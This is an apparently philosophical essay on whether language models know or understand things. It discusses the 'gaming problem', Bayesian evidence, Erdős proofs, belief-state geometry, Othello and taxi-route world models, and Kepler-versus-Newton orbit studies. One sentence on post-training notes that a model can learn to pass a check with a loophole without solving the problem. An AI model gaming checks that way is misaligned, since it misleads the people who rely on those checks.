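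A computer can simulate a storm without producing any wind or water, so the simulation is not a storm. Addition is different, because anything that produces the right total from some numbers has added them. Searle thought minds are like storms in this respect, because they depend on the causal powers of brains as milk depends on the chemistry of mammals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued with him about this for decades, thought minds are like sums. In his view, a brain's job is to take in information and control behaviour, and a system that does the same job has a mind, not just a simulation of one.

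Shieber illustrates the contrast with a cold and fluency in Italian. Peter can pretend to have a cold to stay off school, because a real cold has a hidden cause, a germ, which he lacks. But if Pietro has been speaking perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship for Italian speakers. Shieber says that philosophers who reject the Turing test think of intelligence as like a cold, while its supporters think of it as like fluency.

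Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning looks more like fluency. Models that write out intermediate steps are imitating a person who thinks aloud, and they can use those steps to catch their own errors and reach results they would otherwise miss. Kempt and Lavie argue that imitating the process can be enough to count as reasoning, if reasoning means solving problems or producing new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They admit that the results are brittle and often lack common sense.

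They also deny that these models know or understand anything, in the demanding sense that requires mental states or representations. So they treat reasoning, but not knowing, as a kind of calculation. This position is unusual but not absurd, since a child can do long division correctly without knowing why the method works. They cite experiments in which models got the same results after researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler tokens. In those cases, the calculation that led to the answer was not in the words, which makes it harder to say where a model's reasoning takes place.

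An answer, like a sum, can be correct however it was produced. If Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda and the screen shows "Burundi", she has the right answer and can plan a journey with it. The same answer from Bob's lucky coin toss would have been just as useful to her, but it would not have been knowledge, because knowledge requires a suitable connection between the answer and the fact.

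Whether a perfect imitation of knowledge would itself be knowledge depends on what knowledge requires. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one, but it isn't money because the people who printed it had no authority to do so. If knowledge depends on its origin in the same way, a perfect imitation could lack it. If knowledge depends only on how a system would answer a wide range of questions, and on its not looking the answers up in a giant table, a good enough imitation would have it. Know-how seems closer to this second kind, since we would say that a machine that reliably adds any two numbers can add. Philosophers disagree about how much origin matters for propositional knowledge. Searle's observation that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet therefore can't settle the question unless we already know that simulating knowledge, like simulating a storm, doesn't produce the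 real thing.

### The gaming problem

Block's machine does not refute the evidential reading, which allows that something can imitate a knower without knowing anything. The reading has difficulty with language models because they learned from records of how knowers behave.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, and they first raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel. When an injured animal guards a wound, its behaviour is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal has never read how people behave when something hurts. A language model has processed many descriptions of pain, so it can produce a moving complaint whether or not it feels anything. The model need not intend to deceive, despite the word "gaming", because pretraining rewards text that resembles what people write, and people write a lot about their feelings.

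How far the problem extends to knowledge depends partly on when a system's training explains away its behaviour. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions in *Deflating Deflationism*. The explanation from training must be incompatible with the explanation that credits the system with a mind, and it must be the better of the two. The researchers agree that both conditions are plausibly met for reports of experience, because training on people's reports is enough to account for a model's own.

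For reasoning, they think the explanations often don't compete. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism is a logical one. "It learned to predict text" is compatible with "it learned to add", since learning to add is one way to get better at predicting text with sums in it. They also complain that the explanation from training explains too little on its own, because it fits a model with a general ability as well as it fits one that matches superficial patterns. That seems right, although a sceptic can avoid the complaint by proposing that the model matches superficial patterns and predicting that it will fail when someone alters the task.

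Much of this carries over to knowledge, but a sentence can contain a fact in a way that it cannot contain pain. A system could absorb every description of pain and still feel nothing. A pupil who reads in an atlas that Burundi is south of Rwanda learns the fact itself, and she knows it even though it came from other people's records. So taking an answer from human text does not by itself show that a model fails to know it.

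The gaming problem does far more to undermine the other signs we use to tell that someone knows a subject, such as a confident tone, the right technical terms, a well-ordered explanation, or a hesitation in the right place. These signs are fairly reliable in people, because it takes years to learn to talk like a cardiologist and most people who manage it learn some cardiology along the way. A model can learn to sound like a cardiologist from cardiologists' writing, even where it gets the cardiology wrong.

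In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and others trained smaller language models on answers from ChatGPT, a much stronger system. Human raters at first thought the imitators' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests of accuracy then showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its facts, so the raters, who were asked to judge quality, had in effect judged style. The result doesn't show how accurate current systems are, or what a network learns from trillions of words rather than from a modest set of copied answers.

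### How much a good answer should move us

We can use probability theory to work out how much the evidence weakens. To update the odds that a system knows something, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system has the knowledge, divided by the probability of that behaviour if it doesn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we begin with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that a system knows why ice floats. We ask it, and it gives a clear and correct explanation.

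| | System with no human text to copy | System trained on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good explanation if it knows | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a good explanation if it does not | 0.045 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.125 |
| Odds afterwards | 20 to 4 | 1.125 to 4 |
| Probability afterwards | 83% | 22% |

The two systems could have given the same explanation word for word. It should nearly convince us in the first case but barely change our view in the second, because a system trained on textbooks would probably have produced it anyway.

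Asking for more textbook explanations helps less than one might expect, because the same training would account for all of them. Ten explanations would raise the probability to about 45% only if each counted as independent evidence. A better test is a question that a system without the knowledge would probably get wrong, such as whether ice would float in a made-up liquid with a specified density.

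The figure of 0.80 also depends on the assumption that a system can give the textbook explanation without knowing why ice floats. That is plausible for an explanation, which someone can recite without understanding it, but less clearly so for a bare fact. If a system reliably says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, however we phrase the question, a critic has to say what else knowing it would involve before estimating how often systems without the knowledge would do the same.

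Gilestro also gives the imitation game a Bayesian form. He proposes that evidence about a system's mechanism, including its architecture and training, should set the prior probability that it is intelligent, and that its behaviour should supply the likelihood. To show how much we rely on a system's history, he imagines one of our language models arriving in a probe from another star, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of how it was made. He expects many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent than the same model from a company in California. He accepts that this isn't obviously inconsistent, because the history is evidence about what kind of system it is.

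The table shows a second reason, which is that training changes both the prior probability and how likely a system without the capacity is to behave well. Someone who is more impressed by the probe need not be prejudiced against Californian software, since she may not have been told that the probe was trained on our textbooks.

### Answers nobody had written down

If nobody has answered a question, a language model cannot copy the answer from human text, so a correct answer keeps most of its value as evidence. Mathematics is a good place to look for such answers because people can check them.

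Gilestro describes an experiment that Feng and colleagues published in 2026. They ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five of them, and human mathematicians verified that these were correct. One solution has also been written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Readers do not have to find every gap in that proof themselves, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

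These checks establish that the proofs are correct, but not that they are new. A problem counts as open if the people who keep the list know of no solution, but an obscure paper in the training text may still contain one. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's written reasoning for signs of what they called "subconscious plagiarism", which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Five successes in 700 can be strong evidence of mathematical ability, because even a capable mathematician would fail on most of these problems. Her success rate has to be compared with that of a system that could only rearrange familiar passages. Suppose that she would solve 1 problem in 100 and the rearranger 1 in 10,000. If we treat the problems as independent, five successes and 695 failures favour the capable solver by about ten million to one. We shouldn't take that number seriously, since the two rates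 are invented, but the calculation shows why a few successes can remain strong evidence despite many failures on very hard problems. Luck is also a poor explanation of the successes. A student might guess a numerical answer, but is much less likely to guess a long proof, because every step has to be correct.

This is evidence that the agent can find proofs, which is a kind of know-how, but it is weaker evidence that the agent knew its theorems were true. If an agent presents good and bad proofs with equal confidence, some of the knowledge of which are good belongs to the mathematicians who sort them.

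If we pick two 30-digit numbers at random, their sum has almost certainly never been written down, so a model that gets it right without a calculator has not copied the answer. Post-training on checked answers makes such cases more common because it trains the model to produce correct results. But if the check has a loophole, the model can also learn to pass it without solving the problem.

### Doubts that no evidence could remove

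Some sceptics would not be persuaded by any number of proofs. Gilestro argues that they have fallen into what he calls the mimicry trap. They start out convinced that a certain kind of thing cannot have some capacity. When it behaves in a way that they would accept as evidence of that capacity in anything else, they reclassify the behaviour as imitation, so that no further behaviour could count against their view.

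His most striking case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was an accomplished poet by her early teens. Printers there refused her work in 1772 because they did not believe she had written it. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her on the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but could not produce a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the mistake, not the wrongs done to her. The committee should never have put a poet on trial, but an examination could at least settle its doubt, unlike Jefferson's. He and others took her education as another reason to dismiss her poems as something she had merely absorbed.

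Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to say what a system would have to do to change their minds. Their answer has to describe a test that someone could run and set a standard that we would also apply to a person or an animal. They have to settle on it before the results come in.

This is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims to draw a conclusion from evidence. Someone who discounts textbook answers because of the gaming problem can meet it. She can say in advance that correct answers to questions no text could have settled would impress her, and she would apply the same rule to a student who had seen the exam paper.

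The demand works less well against arguments about what a concept means. One of Gilestro's main targets is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. As Gilestro reconstructs it, Floridi's argument is that intelligence requires processing meanings and language models process only the formal structure of text, so they are not intelligent, whatever they do. Gilestro objects that the argument is a tautology, because no behaviour could count against the conclusion once we accept the two premises.

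But that is true of every valid argument. The question is whether the second premise is true. Gilestro's better objection is that Floridi never says what would show that a model processes meanings. He adds that he would withdraw the charge if someone supplied such a test. A claim about what a word requires can still be reasonable without experimental support. For example, we don't ask what result would persuade us that someone knows a falsehood, because knowing something requires that it be true.

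Gilestro has a stronger case when critics judge people and machines by different standards. Loru and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings matched those of experts 85 to 97% of the time, while people without special training did no better than chance. Yet the researchers called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge because they thought it relied on word associations instead of contextual reasoning. The models may well have only absorbed what others had written about each newspaper's reputation, but most people who know which newspapers to trust learned it in much the same way.

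Gilestro's most general argument is that "real" understanding, as these sceptics use the phrase, makes no difference to a system's behaviour or inner workings. No observation could then tell us whether it was there, and he sees no reason to believe in it. This is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to Block's argument, because Block's machine differs from Aunt Bertha in a way that anyone could discover by opening it. Gilestro also lists several kinds of scepticism that he does not regard as traps, such as the view that a model's words lack the right causal connection to the world. He accepts that the evidence so far doesn't settle whether that view is correct.

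Grzankowski and colleagues respond to sceptics who cite evidence, usually models' mistakes. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would wonder whether she had memorised the questions. Sceptics reason the same way when a model solves a standard problem and then fails a slightly altered one.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model can fail at a task for reasons other than lacking the ability. Language models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. Their second example is an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had just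 died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah.

We say that these people know it was Noah because they correct themselves as soon as someone points out the mistake, and because they answer correctly when the question isn't misleading. If a model does the same, we should excuse its mistakes too. That is harder to do if the mistakes form a pattern, as when a model defines a concept correctly and then regularly misapplies it.

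Grzankowski and colleagues propose treating everyday talk about chatbots as provisional evidence that chatbots have mental states, rather than denying outright that they do. They propose this at least for states such as belief and knowledge, which may not require much of whatever has them, and are more cautious about consciousness. The gaming problem weakens this evidence, since people attribute minds to chatbots largely because chatbots converse like humans, which is what the models learned to do. The researchers' case is stronger where it relies on a definition. On one account they discuss, believing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda means having an internal state that represents this and affects what one says and does in the way beliefs normally do. To find out whether a language model has such a state, we have to look beyond how well it converses and consider what it must have learned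 to predict text so well.

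## What accurate prediction requires of the predictor

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave an example of a word that seems very hard to predict without following what came before it. The text is a long detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, and it stops on the last page, just before the detective names the murderer. Sutskever argued that a system that could predict the name would have to understand the novel.

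The same reasoning applies to nonfiction. Texts have causes, such as a novelist's choice of murderer, a border, a war or a laboratory result, and what comes next in a text depends on them. A predictor that takes these causes into account should make smaller errors than one that doesn't. Pretraining rewards smaller errors, so it should push a network towards learning about whatever produced the text.

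How much we can learn about a system from its predictions of the culprit in a detective novel depends on how good those predictions are. A reader who has lost track of the plot can still beat chance by naming the least suspicious character, and a model may have been trained on reviews that gave the ending away. But if a system put 95% of its probability on the right name in one new novel after another, it is hard to see how it could do so without using the clues.

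### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argued in the same year that predicting a writer's text can require more ability than writing it. He was responding to the idea that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that produce it when multiplied, such as "2021, 43, 47". Whoever made the list could pick 43 and 47 and multiply them. A predictor that reads from left to right gets 2021 first and has to factor it to predict the next two numbers. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

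Ordinary prose has the same asymmetry. A chemist copies a result from her instrument into a paper, while a predictor has to forecast it from the description of the experiment. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the predictor has to anticipate word by word. Predicting exactly which mistake somebody will make also takes more ability than making it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

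Readers' most important objection was that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a real system will reach. No language model factors enormous numbers unaided. One reader pointed out that when people asked ChatGPT for the hash of a word (a scrambled string that a fixed formula computes from it), the answer had the right length and kind of characters but was otherwise nonsense. Others thought that training would mostly improve predictions of easier text, which is far more common, and that a system might memorise the hard cases. Predicting a text after seeing many similar ones is also much easier than working out what its author was thinking.

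Another objection was to Yudkowsky's remark that the models' task is harder than being a human. Brains also predict what their senses will register, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. So the remark seems to compare perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. Yudkowsky agreed that a general comparison of that kind would be false, but said he had meant only that human ability does not limit what a text predictor could learn.

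Another reply drew on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues its own. If it writes that a queen has been captured when she hasn't, it may treat the mistake as a fact and drift further from anything a person would write. Other readers answered that people also make such mistakes and correct them when they look again, which a model can sometimes do if it has room to check its work. This dispute is mainly about long answers, and a system could predict human text very well but recover badly from its own errors.

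Yudkowsky's narrow claim still holds. Nothing about the task of prediction stops a system from learning more than any one writer knew. But the claim is about what the task would reward, so it does not establish how much of that any actual model has learned.

### The lowest possible loss

The mathematics of the loss makes the argument more exact. Let p be the probabilities with which the source of a text produces each possible next token, and q the probabilities that a model assigns. The model's expected loss is the average of −log q over the tokens that the source produces, and it splits into two parts:

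−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the source is even to someone who knows all its probabilities. Learning cannot reduce it. The second term, the divergence between source and model, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by matching the source's probabilities exactly.

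For a whole body of text, we average both terms over all the contexts in which the source produces a token, weighting each context by how often it occurs. Contexts that never occur therefore don't affect the average.

We can work this out in full for a very simple source. Each document records flips of a single coin. In half the documents, the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and in the other half, with probability 0.1. The documents have no label showing which coin was used.

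Before any flips, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability that the document comes from the heads-favouring coin rises to 0.9. The best forecast of another head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.82.

| Flips so far | Probability of the coin that favours heads | Best forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| head | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| head, head | 0.988 | 0.89 |
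| head, tail | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| head, head, tail | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The last two rows both end in a tail, but their best forecasts differ. A predictor that has learned only which flip tends to follow which would give the same forecast for both. To make the best forecasts, it has to keep track of the evidence about the coin, and we can calculate its loss if it doesn't. These are the average losses per flip in long documents, using natural logarithms.

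| What the predictor uses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always forecasts 0.5) | 0.693 |
| Only the last flip | 0.471 |
| All the flips so far | approaches 0.325 |

Either coin has an entropy of 0.325, so no predictor can have a lower average loss in the long run. The predictor that looks only at the last flip has an average loss 0.146 higher than this, and the only way to remove the excess is to use the earlier flips as evidence about the coin.

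With coins, we can calculate the entropy and see how far each predictor is from the best possible score. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. We can measure only a language model's total loss, which is the text's entropy plus the excess caused by the model's imperfect predictions. We don't know by how much better knowledge of the world would reduce that total.

A perfect predictor in this example only has to store the number of heads minus the number of tails, because the odds that the heads-favouring coin was used are 9 raised to that number. It needs nothing we would recognise as a representation of two coins. A machine with no coins could also produce documents with exactly the same distribution, by printing the first flip at random and then using the best forecasts in the first table as its probabilities. Matching the source therefore means matching its probabilities, which different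 mechanisms can share.

Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, thinks this problem affects language models generally. He cites the computer scientist E. Mark Gold's theorem that, for rich enough classes of rules, a learner that sees only examples of correct behaviour can't be sure of ever finding the rule that produced them. A model ends up with some program that fits the text, but it may not be the one we had in mind. To achieve low loss, the predictor must still track every difference in the past that affects what comes next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers who study learning by trial and reward reached a similar idea independently. Some of them define a system's state by what it predicts, without assuming anything hidden behind the predictions.

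### Hidden states that researchers could check

The theorem describes a perfect predictor, so we need experiments to find out what an actual network learns. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network most language models use, on text from sources they had built. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and outputs a token at each move, and the networks were trained only on the tokens.

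An ideal observer who knew how the machine worked would still have to infer which state it was in. She would keep a probability for each state and update it after every token. If the row of numbers η holds her current probabilities, and the matrix T gives the chance of printing the observed token and moving from each state to each other state, her new probabilities are

η′ = ηT / (the sum of the entries of ηT)

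For the two coins, she starts with (0.5, 0.5). After seeing heads, she multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.1 to get (0.45, 0.05), then divides by their sum, 0.5, to get (0.9, 0.1). Statisticians call such a set of probabilities a belief state, but whether a network that contains one believes anything is a separate question.

The first source had three hidden states and printed three different tokens. A belief state for it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the states. The points an ideal observer would visit form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers making up the network's internal activity at its final layer, used linear regression to find the plane in that activity that best matched the observer's probabilities, and saw the same fractal there.

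A regression with 64 input variables might produce such a pattern by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during the model's training. It was still there when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that these no longer matched the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

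The second source is more informative because different belief states can give the same prediction for the next bit. The machine prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. The first bit does not help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 either way. But the observer needs the first bit to predict the third, which will equal the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1.

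This source has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast of the next token. The researchers measured the distances between the network's internal representations of these states. These closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no fit). They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network preserved distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. It did so because training scores every position in a text, and a network that discards the first bit will predict the third badly.

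This is good evidence that training on the next token can teach a network about more than the next token. The experiments were tiny, though, with three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. Shai and colleagues also showed that the belief states could be read from the network, but did not test whether the network used them to make its predictions. For natural language, a full belief state would need far more dimensions than a network has, so a model could at best hold a compressed version.

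*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can carry out a restricted form of the update. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to how networks break a hidden process into parts. Both build on the same mathematical account of an ideal observer. Extending this work from artificial sources to ordinary language models is harder. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attempted it by searching a large pretrained model for groups of internal features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional relatives. Passive prediction and active intervention both supported interpreting the arrangement as a belief geometry in only one cluster, and the paper leaves open whether such structures exist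 for things like the topic or grammar of a text.

### A board that the network never saw

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. A world model here means an internal representation that matches the structure of what it represents and that the system uses. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to predict moves from game transcripts, which list only the squares played. They gave the network neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

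The network's suggested moves were nearly always legal. To find out how it produced them, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what information can be read from it. A probe could identify which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. The researchers then altered the activity to represent a slightly different board, and the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

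*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this is impressive with a story about a bird that listens to people calling out their moves in a game. The bird begins to call out its own moves, which are nearly always legal. Then somebody finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the current position. It would be natural to conclude that the bird keeps track of the game and uses the grid to choose its calls. The conclusion would be much firmer if moving a few seeds changed the calls, which is roughly what happened in the intervention on the network.

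Millière and Buckner's general principle is that an internal state has to carry information about a feature and the system has to use that information. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition, since a network might contain information that doesn't affect its output. The intervention is evidence that the system uses the information.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network, which predicts both players' moves in turn, records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever is about to play. Earlier linear probes, which can draw only straight boundaries, had done badly because they were trained to detect the wrong categories, and this made the board seem to be stored in a complicated way. Linear probes trained on the new categories worked,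 and a simple change along the corresponding direction altered the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board even from a network with a single layer.

Shai and colleagues point out that something like this follows from their theory. In a game where everything is visible, the current position determines which moves can follow, so an ideal predictor's belief state is the board position.

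Later studies complicated this result. Researchers who examined the Othello network in 2024 concluded that its calculations resembled a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, more than one coherent model of the game. When researchers looked for a stricter test than whether the next move is legal, they also found that how well a network learns depends on the games it is trained on.

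### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

Next-step accuracy can be misleading. In an extreme example, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that has no information about the board and picks a column at random will still get a nearly perfect next-move score, because columns are seldom full and its move will be legal in more than 99% of positions.

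They proposed two better tests. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognize which continuations are possible after only one of them.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for trips through Manhattan. The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi records, and the routes came from a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of each turn. One set of routes contained only shortest paths, a second added random variations to mimic traffic, and a third consisted of random wandering.

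On new journeys, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Using a probe, the researchers could usually identify from a model's internal activity which intersection the taxi had reached. The models did much worse on the new tests. The last column below gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced one turn in ten, on average, with a random legal one.

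| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

(The figures of 100% in the second column are rounded, since no model was perfect.)

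Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that the model's errors were not occasional mistakes in using an accurate map.

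These results are a serious warning about relying on probes and next-step accuracy, but they don't show that the three models learned equally little about the streets. The model trained on random wandering distinguished different situations almost perfectly and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three turns in four were random. Something in it must track location fairly well, even though its reconstructed map looks strange. The other two models' poor results are partly due to their training routes. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that led away from the destination, and the tests count that as an error because a street is there.

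The same tests separated two Othello networks that had scored similarly on earlier measures. One network had learned from championship games and the other from artificially generated ones. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the first network failed to treat the two openings alike. It also failed immediately when the researchers forced it off its preferred line of play. The second network did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after being forced off its line. Expert players choose sensible moves, so their games omit much of what the rules allow.

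Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for treating such sets alike. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it shows that the mismatch can arise in a system trained on a huge range of text, as well as in small networks trained on narrow data.

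### Orbits without gravity

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network trained only to predict planetary orbits would get from Johannes Kepler's description of them to Isaac Newton's explanation. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to many other things.

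Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' successive positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to do this, but the forces this network predicted were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that summarised its outputs, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that was given the masses, velocities and positions directly.

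Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe because it tests how a model generalises from a few examples, rather than what can be read from its activity. They also applied it to Othello, giving boards arbitrary labels, training networks on a few of them and checking whether two games that reached the same board received the same label. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, while one with no such training scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, networks often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had recovered enough of the board for their original task of predicting moves.

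*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure on orbits to how the original researchers had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. The paper found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find the law.

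Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates instead of tokens and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how much of the past their input included.

| Past positions available | Fit to the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit to the gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
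| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Networks given many past positions represented the ellipse, as Kepler had, while those given only two represented the force, as Newton had. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating one step at a time. In this experiment, the pressure to predict well therefore favoured Kepler's model, which explains less than Newton's.

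I would not describe the Keplerian networks as having learned nothing about the world, since the planets really do move in ellipses.

### Why a good predictor can have a bad map

This is consistent with the theorem about the lowest possible loss, because real models do not reach that minimum. A model with a loss only slightly above it can still have failed to learn a lot. Suppose a distinction matters for only one token in 10,000, and on that token a model that ignores the distinction has to guess between two equally likely options, while a better model would be certain. Ignoring the distinction raises the average loss by only about 0.00007. Training therefore exerts very little pressure to fix the problem, but the model will be guessing whenever a user asks about that distinction.

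Vafa and colleagues prove a matching result in their setting: a model has recovered the whole system of rules if the next tokens it permits are exactly right after every valid sequence. But a model that is very nearly right may have recovered almost none of the system, as the Connect Four example shows.

The theorem also applies only to contexts that the source produces. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so predictions made after a wrong turn don't affect the loss. Even a model that reached the exact minimum loss on shortest paths could predict anything after a detour. The training set of random walks did include such situations, and the model trained on it handled them.

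Finally, the data may fit several accounts equally well. The simulations of Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was very nearly a perfect ellipse and nothing in the sequences favoured Newton's account over Kepler's. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network trained on positions has almost no evidence of how strong the force is. To distinguish Newton's account from Kepler's, the training data would need to include something like a passing star or planets heavy enough to disturb each other.

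So the argument from prediction shows that there is pressure on a model to track the world, and that this pressure increases with the variety of texts a fact affects. Burundi's location matters to travel writing, trade statistics, accounts of refugees and descriptions of the weather. A shortcut that works for one of these will often fail for another, so a model can improve many predictions at once by representing where the country is. If a fact appears only in one stock sentence, there is no such pressure, because memorising the sentence works just as well. To find out whether a particular model has learned a particular subject properly, we have to test it, by intervening on its internal states or by giving it the equivalent of a detour.

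Even where the pressure is strong, it pushes the model to predict what people write, as with the old newspaper that gave Bonn as the capital. Usually some writers are right and others wrong, and a model that has to predict both an atlas and a careless blogger does better if it represents both where Burundi is and where the blogger thinks it is. Low loss on their writing doesn't determine which location the model will give when Alice asks.

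## How far human knowing is also prediction and imitation

Alice has never been to Burundi. She knows it lies south of Rwanda because a teacher told her or she read it in an atlas, and she learned the words for saying so by listening to other people. If we distrust a language model's answer because the model learned by predicting and copying what people write, we may have to distrust hers too. This is a parity argument, a defense of something on the grounds that a case nobody doubts has the same supposed defect.

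1. People learn much of what they know by predicting what comes next and by copying others.
2. People know many things.
3. Therefore learning by prediction and copying does not rule out knowing.
4. Therefore the fact that a language model learned in these ways does not show that it knows nothing.

The conclusion removes an objection to saying that models know things, but it does not show that they do. Similarly, the fact that two pupils attended the same lessons does not show that both learned algebra.

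Prediction may be compatible with knowledge without being enough for it. People predict and copy, but they also look at things, handle them and find out that they were wrong. So a sceptic who means that models do *nothing except* predict text can accept all four steps of the argument and say that people know things because of everything else they do.

### A job and a species

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a version of the parity argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He criticizes the mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy and, like Keller and Eisenmann, compares training with evolution.

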